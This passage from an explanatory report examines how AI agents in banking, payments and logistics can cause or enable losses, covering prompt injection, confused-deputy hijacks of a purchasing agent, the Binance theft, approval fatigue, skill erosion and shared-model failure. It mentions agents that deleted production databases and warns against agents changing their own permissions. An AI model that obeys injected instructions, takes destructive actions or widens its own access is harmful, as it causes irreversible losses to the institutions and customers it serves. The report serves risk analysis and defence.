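Publicity also affects which accidents anyone can count. The two deletions at Railway used the same command, but antjanlaban's received one staff reply on a support forum, while Crane's attracted press coverage and led Railway to change its product within about a week. A collection built from news reports would probably include only Crane's and so overstate the share of deletions that AI agents cause.

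Other biases hide accidents, since companies can repair a failure without telling anyone. The public learned of Kiro's part in the AWS interruption only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Early reports can also exaggerate the loss. Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone, and anyone who recorded the case that weekend would have missed the later recovery.

Surveys that ask managers about AI incidents at least include firms that had none. But their results depend on what managers consider an AI incident, and Amazon would presumably not count the December incident as one.

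## How can money and goods be lost through an AI system?

An institution whose AI system can pay, trade or order goods faces two kinds of loss. The system may make a transaction that is valid but wrong, which every computer along the way accepts although nobody wanted it. Or someone without the authority to move money or goods may get the system to do it for them. None of the four accidents at software companies involved a thief, but these institutions have to consider theft because money attracts thieves.

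### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented case of valid but wrong transactions involved software that followed fixed rules and had no AI agent. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled around 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its automatic order router traded shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

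The router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to trading venues. The old function, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when it had filled an order.

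In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a colleague to check the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth.

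The defective code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trades also moved the prices of dozens of stocks.

Knight could have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Once trading began, senior staff saw positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic stop at that limit would probably have prevented nearly all the loss.

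The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. It criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also pointed to a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. Knight had fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could make similar errors. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale.

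### Which lessons apply to AI agents

The trading venues had no obvious reason to refuse Knight's orders, since each one was valid by itself. A payment network would likewise have no obvious reason to refuse an AI agent's misdirected payment. Leftover capabilities are another common problem. Power Peg did no harm for nine years, and PocketOS's token did none until an agent found it. Knight's staff also tried to diagnose the router while it was still trading. An institution that runs agents needs a way to stop them before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

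AI agents are less predictable than Power Peg, which limits the comparison. Power Peg was ordinary code, so an engineer could read it, and a second technician could have found the error by comparing eight servers. An agent can behave differently when given the same task twice, and there may be no faulty line to find.

Knight's error was also easy to detect, because a simple count would have shown thousands of trades for a single order. A count would not reveal that the hypothetical payment-repair agent was sending money to the wrong accounts, because 10,000 failed payments would go in each day and 10,000 repaired ones would come out. To find the bad repairs, the bank would have to judge whether each account belongs to the right payee, which is the task it gave the agent.

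Speed is less of a problem for the payment-repair agent than it was for Knight, whose router made roughly 1,500 trades a second. The agent releases one payment about every nine seconds. But Knight could trade out of its unwanted positions and lost about 7% of their value, while a bank that pays a stranger can lose the full amount.

### How someone else can direct an agent

Unlike Power Peg, an AI agent reads text and acts on it. Some of that text comes from strangers, who could use it to persuade the agent to do what they want.

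*Prompt injection* works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it's working on as text in the same input. Developers can mark which part is which, but the model may still follow a command in an email it was supposed to summarise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A web page that an agent finds through a search can also contain hidden instructions. The agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions, but expect controls on input to provide only partial protection.

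The payment-repair agent is vulnerable to fraud because it reads customer messages and can change account numbers. A fraudster can write to say that a supplier's bank details have changed, an old trick that also works on clerks. Prompt injection adds instructions aimed at the software, perhaps in text that a human reader would never see. The agent is not permitted to change the amount of a payment, but this gives little protection against a thief who can redirect the payment to another account.

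A thief with *stolen agent credentials*, such as secret keys or tokens, can send commands straight to the payment system. This bypasses the model, so any caution it learned in training offers no protection. Monitoring may not catch the commands quickly, because they come from an identity that the organisation trusts. Credentials are easiest to steal when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly.

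A *confused deputy* is a trusted agent that someone uses to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. That person can be a legitimate user, like the insider in the agencies' example who got a software-update agent to delete firewall logs. This can happen when the system checks the agent's permissions but not those of the person asking. In principle the remedy is to check the requester's authority every time, but this is hard because an agent may act on a mixture of emails, records and other agents' output, with no single requester to check. Prompt injection is one way for an outsider to create a confused deputy.

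### How an attacker hijacks the purchasing agent

The agencies' guidance of May 2026 applies these ideas to the hypothetical purchasing agent described earlier. The organisation gives the agent broad permissions to avoid delays and reviews them only once. Over time, other agents come to accept its output by default. An attacker then hijacks the agent through a minor tool to change contracts and approve payments.

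Someone rated the tool low-risk because it can do little by itself. But the attacker can use it to send the agent carefully worded requests that an ordinary user has no authority to make. The agent then acts as a confused deputy, carrying out the requests with its own authority.

The most dangerous part is probably that the attacker can both edit contracts and approve payments. They can create a genuine-looking debt and then pay it without needing another person to release the money. Companies have long split such duties between employees for this reason, and the agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with human approval for high-stakes actions. The scenario is invented, so it shows how such a theft could work but not how often one happens.

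### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports the findings of the company's initial investigation.

The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. The engineer worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and send cryptocurrency. Binance discovered the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed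 chief executive of a company that didn't exist. The fake employer then asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five internet-connected wallets. They then took other currencies, including bitcoin.

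Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this wasn't enough to stop the thieves. Staff also had to develop new procedures to revoke the thieves' authorisations, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials, and says "none of it required a model". Cybore makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in the threat of fake interviews, but the list fits Binance's findings.

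The AI tool's importance is much harder to judge, because The Straits Times and Constantin don't explain what it was, what permissions it had or whether it acted without confirmation. It could have been a coding agent with access to colleagues' computers or a chatbot that revealed a password, which would be very different problems. The attackers had already spent months on the job and might well have found another way to reach the wallet developers. Constantin's opening suggests that the tool was used "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but according to the article's chronology, the attackers did that nine days later with stolen credentials and a script. On this evidence, AI played an indirect part in the theft.

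Binance said in its early *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence of leaked private keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers from a wallet. The thieves apparently didn't need the keys, because they could get Binance's own service to sign transfers for them. This also looks like a confused deputy, though the software may not have involved AI.

### How an agent gets authority to pay

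Anyone who holds an ordinary wallet's private key can spend everything in the wallet. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that such a key is therefore a poor fit for an AI agent, as is an unrestricted company card. The owner should instead give the agent limited authority, starting with a *mandate* that sets out what the agent may do on the owner's behalf. The owner then turns as much of the mandate as possible into limits that software can enforce. With *delegated signing*, for instance, the agent might get a temporary key that works only for certain payments, while the owner keeps the main key.

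In Gong's example, an agent that monitors financial risk needs a price feed because some collateral has become volatile. It gets a quote from a data supplier, checks that the supplier is on its approved list and that the fee is below its spending cap, and then pays. The supplier returns signed proof of delivery, which the agent attaches to its risk report with the receipt. The limits suit this agent because it makes small purchases from known suppliers. They suit the invented payment-repair agent less well:

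| Limit | What it does | Effect on the payment-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Blocks payments above a set amount or daily total | Weak, because a normal day's payments already add up to a large sum |
| Approved list | Allows payments only to known accounts | Safer, but blocks many genuine corrections |
| Expiry time | Ends the authority automatically | Limits how long a thief can use a stolen key |
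| Approval threshold | Sends large payments to a person | Protects large payments but not small ones |
| Revocation | Cancels the authority | Stops only payments not yet released |

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total an agent can send. If the agent can send at most *p* per payment, makes *r* payments an hour and runs for *t* hours before someone revokes its authority, the bank can lose up to *p* × *r* × *t*. With a cap of £5,000, the two-hour fault considered earlier could lose the bank about £4.2 million. It would be better to cap the total the agent may send to accounts the payee has never used before. This would restrict the payments a thief would want without affecting most ordinary ones.

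Gong recommends enforcing strict limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's other software misbehaves. Deciding whether a payee is appropriate, not just permitted, takes more judgement, and Gong leaves that to other controls such as anomaly thresholds and human review. The proposal is sensible but theoretical. Gong also notes that the industry has no common standard yet for recording the evidence behind an agent's payment.

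Limits also do little to detect manipulation. Gong points out that an attacker can manipulate an agent without making it break a narrow rule, for example by keeping every theft below the cap. A cap also gives no protection if the agent, or whoever has hijacked it, can raise it. The six agencies therefore advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions.

### When settlement is final

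Settlement is final once the sender can no longer cancel the transfer. A bank that discovers a misdirected payment after that point can ask the receiving bank for help, but the recipient may already have moved the money. Many cryptocurrencies have no central operator who could reverse a transfer, so the victim has to persuade other companies to freeze the stolen assets before the thief moves them out of reach.

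By 3 November, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, although frozen assets still have to be recovered. Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that the company also promised to cover customers' losses and had replaced 98% of the affected assets, largely from its own funds.

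When an agent makes payments that cannot be reversed, the important checks have to happen before it signs them. A daily review of the logs would have come too late to stop the Binance thieves.

### Goods

Goods can be lost in the same two ways. Suppose a wholesaler's agent reads "40" on a request and orders 40 pallets when the shop wanted 40 boxes. The order is valid, so the supplier has no reason to refuse it. Or suppose a haulage company's agent updates delivery addresses from customers' emails, and a thief hides an instruction in one of them. The agent can divert the goods without controlling the lorry, because the driver will go to whatever address is on the job sheet.

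Goods usually travel more slowly than money, so the company may have time to phone the driver. But once a stranger has unloaded the lorry, the cargo may be as hard to recover as a settled payment. Spending limits wouldn't have helped the haulage company either, because changing a delivery address costs nothing.

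## Do human approval and manual fallback still protect a service?

To guard against misdirected payments or diverted lorries, institutions usually require a person to approve irreversible steps and keep some staff who can do the job themselves if the software fails. Automation tends to weaken both protections. Approvers need enough time and information to notice that something is wrong, and the staff who take over need practice, working systems and enough colleagues.

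### Why people approve what they shouldn't

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

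Trained professionals also follow wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%, getting most of the misleading cases wrong.

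Neither experiment took place in a bank, so the percentages can't predict how many bad payments a clerk would release. But the same thing seems to have happened at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev let an agent run a command because its reasoning sounded logical, and the command deleted his database.

*Approval fatigue* is a separate problem in which people check less carefully as requests pile up. It can affect even someone who started the day suspicious of the software.

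Suppose the invented bank makes a clerk confirm payment repairs again, and the clerk gets 400 of them in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds per repair, or 63 if the clerk takes an hour of breaks. If a proper check takes two minutes, as assumed earlier, the clerk can check 240 repairs in eight hours and must approve the other 160 without a proper check. A clerk who catches 80% of errors in the repairs checked properly and none in the rest will catch 48% overall.

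The clerk also gets little practice at rejecting repairs. With one error in every thousand repairs, the clerk sees a bad one about every two and a half working days. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and would probably think the job was going well.

### How often users let agents run unapproved

The best usage data come from coding agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The agent also worked for longer without interruption. The longest 0.1% of its uninterrupted stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

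Users who do see the requests rarely refuse them. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue, though people often treat it as proof, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Judging the safeguard requires knowing what share of harmful requests users approve, which an overall approval rate can't show.

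Automatic approval may also have risen because experienced users switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. Anthropic found that they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Intervening after an error is reasonable when a programmer can restore earlier code, but not when a bank can't recall a payment.

### The outages of November 2026

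Approval can also fail when the approver is alert. The most prominent recent example involves ordinary software updates, and AI played only an indirect part.

On Monday 16 November 2026, thousands of American bank customers had trouble reaching their accounts or sending money after a fault at JPMorgan Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, 2026). The next day, an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, was offline. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) lists both among a week of disruptions that also hit Apple and United Airlines.

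The common explanation for the outages is that AI models had found security flaws much faster than before, and staff rushed to install *patches* (updates that fix such flaws) because attackers had similar models. Some patches broke the systems they were supposed to protect. The evidence for this explanation is stronger for some outages than for others.

The evidence about what caused the NSA outage is fairly good. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to the patching of PHP, a programming language used to run websites. *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* (CBS News) and *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) both report this. The two explanations are compatible, since patching is a kind of maintenance.

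The cause of the bank outages is less clear. JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", which could describe a bad patch or a fault that had been there for years. According to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to both the bank outages and the NSA's. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, then blamed recent banking glitches on "real-time AI cybersecurity patching", in the words of *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

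Reporters disagree on which banks had an outage. Forlini names Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan. Bussewitz and Sweet found that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working on the Monday, and that the problems mainly affected Chase's customers and people trying to transact with Chase.

Much of the press coverage also goes back to a single report. The Washington Sun cited three people familiar with private conversations in which Wall Street executives and the NSA blamed rushed fixes. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats this but warns that the publication had not verified it. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relies on the same report, despite its much more confident headline. All three articles depend on the same anonymous sources, so they don't corroborate each other. Banks and agencies also have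 some reason to favor this explanation, because fixing security flaws too fast sounds better than failing to test an update.

Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained a week later that "no one has fully explained anything". ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes him alongside analysts who find the official account plausible. It is plausible, but it doesn't fit every outage that week, since officials traced the US flight stoppage to work on replacing old cables.

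### Who approved the patches?

People, rather than autonomous AI systems, approved these changes. The AI models found flaws and perhaps recommended fixes, but accounts of the process describe staff approving and installing the patches. Moynihan's own bank needed thousands of people for this "AI cybersecurity patching". These accounts describe human approval only in general terms, however, and neither JPMorgan nor the NSA has published a record of who signed off the change that went wrong, or what that person knew.

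Bank of America had 3,000 staff working on security flaws found by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding them, and temporarily added 1,000 outside contractors (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). The bank spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but that sum also covers work on money-laundering rules, so the cost of the patching alone is unclear.

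Hiring a third more people may not be enough to keep up with the growth in patches. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. If the bank's workload had grown in the same proportion, each person would have had about six times as many fixes to handle, even after the hiring. This is only a rough illustration, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update and a bank runs plenty of software that Microsoft didn't write.

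Testing time also shrank. Emergency patches went into core infrastructure "within hours, often without the full testing cycle", according to Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company and is quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). He says this is dangerous because the patches change components that everything else depends on, such as the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. A patch can be correct by itself and still stop an old program that relied on the previous behaviour.

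Amit Shah, founder of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If that's right, giving the approver more time wouldn't have helped much. The approver can't judge whether an update will break the payments system from a screen that shows only the severity of a security flaw. They would need a list of the programs that use the component, and preferably the result of installing the patch on a copy of the system.

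### Bad implementation or a necessary phase?

Shah calls the outages "a failure of implementation". On this view, the institutions bought fast tools for finding flaws and connected them to slow procedures for fixing them, without telling the approvers what might break. John Cosgrove, an adviser on security and resilience, blames earlier decisions. He told The Straits Times that banks had used AI to pursue efficiency and cut costs, and had built up a "technical deficit" that left them unable to keep up.

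Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees. He told Forlini that enterprises have to go through this phase, in which the number of discovered flaws rises, peaks and then falls as they repair the underlying software. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse.

The comparison is fair about the danger of waiting, since attackers can read about a flaw as soon as its patch comes out, but less fair about the outages. A transport department announces a closure and signposts a diversion, while Chase's customers just found that they couldn't get at their money. The US government seems to want outages handled more like planned closures. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said the government would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect, according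 to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*.

The dispute is partly about how many patches were urgent. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told The Straits Times that 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026, and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. If a bank could tell which flaws attackers would use, it could install those patches at once and test the rest properly. It can't know for certain in advance, and attackers may start using another unpatched flaw next week. Still, the low figure makes it hard to believe that every skipped test was unavoidable.

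Both sides could be right about different patches. Rushing a fix may well be worth an outage if attackers are already using the flaw, but it probably isn't if the flaw is obscure and the system has no outside connection. Nobody outside the institutions can say how much of the disruption was necessary without knowing which flaws the failed patches were supposed to fix.

### Bainbridge's argument about taking over

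When approval fails, staff may have to run the service by hand. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people slow and unreliable.
2. They can't automate everything, so they leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails.
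3. People lose skills that they don't use, and new staff never acquire them.
4. The system hands over control when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than the normal job did.

An operator who was excellent ten years ago may therefore be a beginner when an emergency comes. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators need time to understand what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who takes over from a failed automatic system has no such time to prepare.

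She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training. Institutions have a strong incentive to do the opposite, because if an agent has run smoothly for two years, the budget for training staff to do its job by hand looks like an obvious cut.

### Does the skill really go?

Recent evidence mostly supports Bainbridge, with some important exceptions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done *without* the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after, so if the drop reflects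 a loss of skill, the loss occurred within months.

Skill loss may not explain the whole drop. The study compared different patients at different times and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of it.

The evidence on pilots is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off the automation at various points. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

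Payment repair is nearly all thinking, so the pilots' results should not reassure a bank much. The closest case to a bank's back office is an accounting firm described by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). When the firm stopped using the software it had relied on to manage its clients' fixed assets, it discovered how much its accountants had forgotten. The case shows that a loss of skill can stay hidden for as long as the software works, though a single firm can't show how common the problem is.

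### How long can people keep a service going?

Skilled staff can't keep a service running by hand if there are too few of them. Suppose the hypothetical payment-repair agent is switched off and a clerk needs six minutes to repair a payment by hand. The 10,000 payments that fail each day would take 1,000 hours to repair, or 125 clerks working eight-hour shifts. The bank has kept 20 clerks, who can repair 1,600 payments a day.

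If *a* payments arrive each day and the clerks can handle *m*, the queue grows by *a* − *m* a day. A payment that joins the queue after *t* days will wait (*a* − *m*)*t*/*m* days, assuming the clerks take the oldest first. The longest the bank can rely on its clerks before new arrivals face a wait of more than *W* days is therefore:

*t* = *W* × *m* / (*a* − *m*)

If payments can wait at most one day, the 20 clerks give the bank about four and a half hours. Payments that fail after that will miss the limit unless the agent comes back or extra staff arrive. Tripling the staff to 60 would give it about 22 hours, nearly five times as long. The bank can also extend this time by repairing urgent payments, such as wages, first. But someone has to decide beforehand which payments are urgent, and the clerks have to be able to find them in the queue.

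Access to data is the other common weak point. The clerks need all the records the agent used, and a list of the payments it had already released so that they don't send any twice. If the manual screens use the same database and login system as the agent, a faulty patch can disable both. Clerks also can't take over if their permission to release payments lapsed when the agent was introduced, even if they remember how to do the job.

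The NSA said that its "mission-critical capabilities" kept working during the outage because its infrastructure has several layers of redundancy. Fallback may have worked as intended here, although the agency gave no details. By Friday 20 November, three days after the network was reported offline, DiMolfetta's sources said it appeared to be fixed. Few banks could serve customers manually for that long.

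### Confidence without rehearsal

Banks can test their manual fallback by switching the AI system off and seeing how staff cope, but many haven't tried. In July 2026 the consulting firm KPMG reported a survey of 150 British banking executives, of whom 93% believed they could keep operating through a large-scale AI disruption. Yet 26% had run no scenario test for the failure of AI-enabled systems, and another 47% had run only one.

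These groups must overlap. Only 7% did not express confidence, so at least 19% of the executives, about 28 people, felt ready without having tested anything. Some of them could work at the same bank, so the figures don't give the share of *banks* that are unprepared.

KPMG sells advice on risk and regulation and gets more business when banks worry about their preparations, which is a reason to be wary of its talk of "over-confidence". The 26% is harder to dismiss, because executives have little to gain from admitting that they've run no test. The 93% is much weaker evidence, since it reflects only what executives believe. Three quarters of them also said that AI was vital or very important to their core operations, so a bank that has misjudged its fallback may discover the mistake during an outage that affects its customers.

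## Why might many institutions fail at once?

A bank planning its manual fallback usually assumes that the rest of the sector is working, so its customers can pay with another bank's card and it can hire contractors who aren't busy elsewhere. Neither option works if many banks are in trouble at the same time.

Many institutions could fail at once through common exposure, where they all use something with the same fault, or through contagion, where a fault at one institution spreads to others. Common exposure can affect banks that have never dealt with each other, while contagion can reach a bank that uses completely different software. Cutting the links between banks can stop contagion, but it doesn't protect them from a fault in a model they all rent.

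### A hundred banks and one model

Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance a year of a serious failure, such as losing their payment service for days. On average, one bank would fail each year. If the failures are independent, 20 or more banks would fail in the same year only about once in 40 billion billion years.

Now suppose half of each bank's risk comes from an AI model that all 100 rent. The model has a 0.5% chance a year of a fault that stops every bank using it, and each bank has another 0.5% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each bank's own risk is still almost exactly 1%, but all 100 now fail together about once in 200 years. If the banks split evenly between two models with unrelated faults, the result is different again:

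| | No shared model | One shared model | Two models, 50 banks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank's yearly risk | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Years in which no bank fails | 37% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 or more banks fail in a year | Practically never | Once in 200 years | Once in 100 years |
| All 100 fail in a year | Practically never | Once in 200 years | Once in 40,000 years |

Sharing a model makes the banks look safer because they have more years without any failure. There is a 90% chance that the shared fault won't occur in 20 years, so a supervisor who judged the model by its record would probably approve of it. Checking the banks one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each bank could correctly report a 1% risk.

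The example is exaggerated because the fault in it stops every bank. Real banks would use the model for different jobs, and some would have a working fallback.

### Why more agents don't dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put this argument into general form. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. They consider a *fleet*, a population of agents built on the same underlying model, and split the harm each agent does into two parts:

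harm from one agent = *J* + *ξ*

Here *ξ* is the harm from an agent's own faults, which is independent across agents and has mean *μ*. *J* is the harm from a shared fault, such as a bad model update or a prompt injection that works on every copy. It equals *M* with probability *p* and is otherwise zero. As the fleet grows, the average of *ξ* across agents approaches *μ*, but the average of *J* stays as variable as before because *J* is the same for every agent.

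Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by *expected shortfall*, the average harm in the worst outcomes. If the worst outcomes are the worst 1% of years, and *p* is no more than 1%, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet is:

*M* × *p* / 0.01 + *μ*

Suppose an agent's own faults cost an average of £1,000 a year, and a shared fault, which has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, costs £100,000 per agent. The average yearly cost is £1,500 per agent, but the average across the worst 1% of years is £51,000. That figure is about the same for 1,000 agents as for a million. Without the shared fault, even the worst years would cost a very large fleet only about £1,000 per agent.

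A common way to make agents safer is to have a second agent check the first one's work. The invented bank might do this for payment repairs. If both agents run on a model that misreads one foreign account format, the second will probably approve the first one's mistakes.

Nagaraj and Lee take their mathematics from models of loan portfolios. It is sound, but the result is not very surprising because it follows almost directly from assuming that a shared fault exists. The result does not show how likely such a fault is. They describe all their parameters as illustrative and call fitting them to real data the central open problem.

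They conclude that regulators need to limit shared dependence on any one model beforehand, because monitoring can't remove the risk. This argument is convincing for irreversible actions that no check stops. If the bank can reverse the harm, finding the fault quickly should reduce *M*, so monitoring still helps.

### Do different models make the same errors?

Renting different models protects banks from simultaneous failures only if the models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

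Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Banks would normally choose from among the best models, so their systems could make the same mistakes even if they used different developers.

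Attacks can also transfer between models, though unevenly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that made small open models obey harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of cases but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2.1%. The exact rates mean little now that those models are obsolete, but the difference between them shows that a second model may give a lot of protection or hardly any.

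None of these studies tested agents repairing payments. Still, partly shared errors would greatly change the table's figures. If the two models shared half their faults, all 100 banks would fail together about once in 400 years instead of once in 40,000. A second model is probably most useful against faults confined to one supplier, such as a botched update or an outage, and least useful against errors that both models learned from similar data.

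### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known recent example of common exposure involved an ordinary software error, not AI. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows. Early on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small configuration file that made the software look for a 21st value when only 20 were supplied. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the software tried to read memory outside its limits and crashed the computers running it.

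CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction, and staff had to repair them individually. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals.

Every computer received the file straight from CrowdStrike, so separating the airlines' networks from each other would not have prevented the crashes. Sending the file to a few customers first would have helped far more, because the same error in a trial on 1% of the machines might have crashed only about 85,000. Delta was slow to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines were mostly back to normal much sooner.

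An AI supplier can also change a model for all its customers at once, but a resulting fault might be harder to detect than CrowdStrike's, which customers noticed within minutes. A model that starts misreading one account format keeps running, and a trial on 1% of customers won't catch the error unless somebody checks where the money went.

### The contagion threshold

A fault can spread from one agent to another only if they are linked, for example by shared tools or credentials. In the second part of their model, Nagaraj and Lee give each agent an average of *c* links and let a fault pass along each link with probability *q*. One affected agent then passes the fault to an average of *β* = *c* × *q* further agents.

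If *β* is below 1, the fault dies out after reaching a handful of agents. If it is above 1, the fault can take over a large share of the fleet, *S*, which satisfies:

*S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*)

In a fleet of 1,000 agents with ten links each, a fault that passes along 5% of links has a *β* of 0.5 and reaches two agents on average, including the one where it started. If the fault passes along 15% of links, *β* is 1.5. The fault then has a 58% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it reaches about 580 agents. A sector could therefore have only small incidents for years as it adds connections, and then have a very large one.

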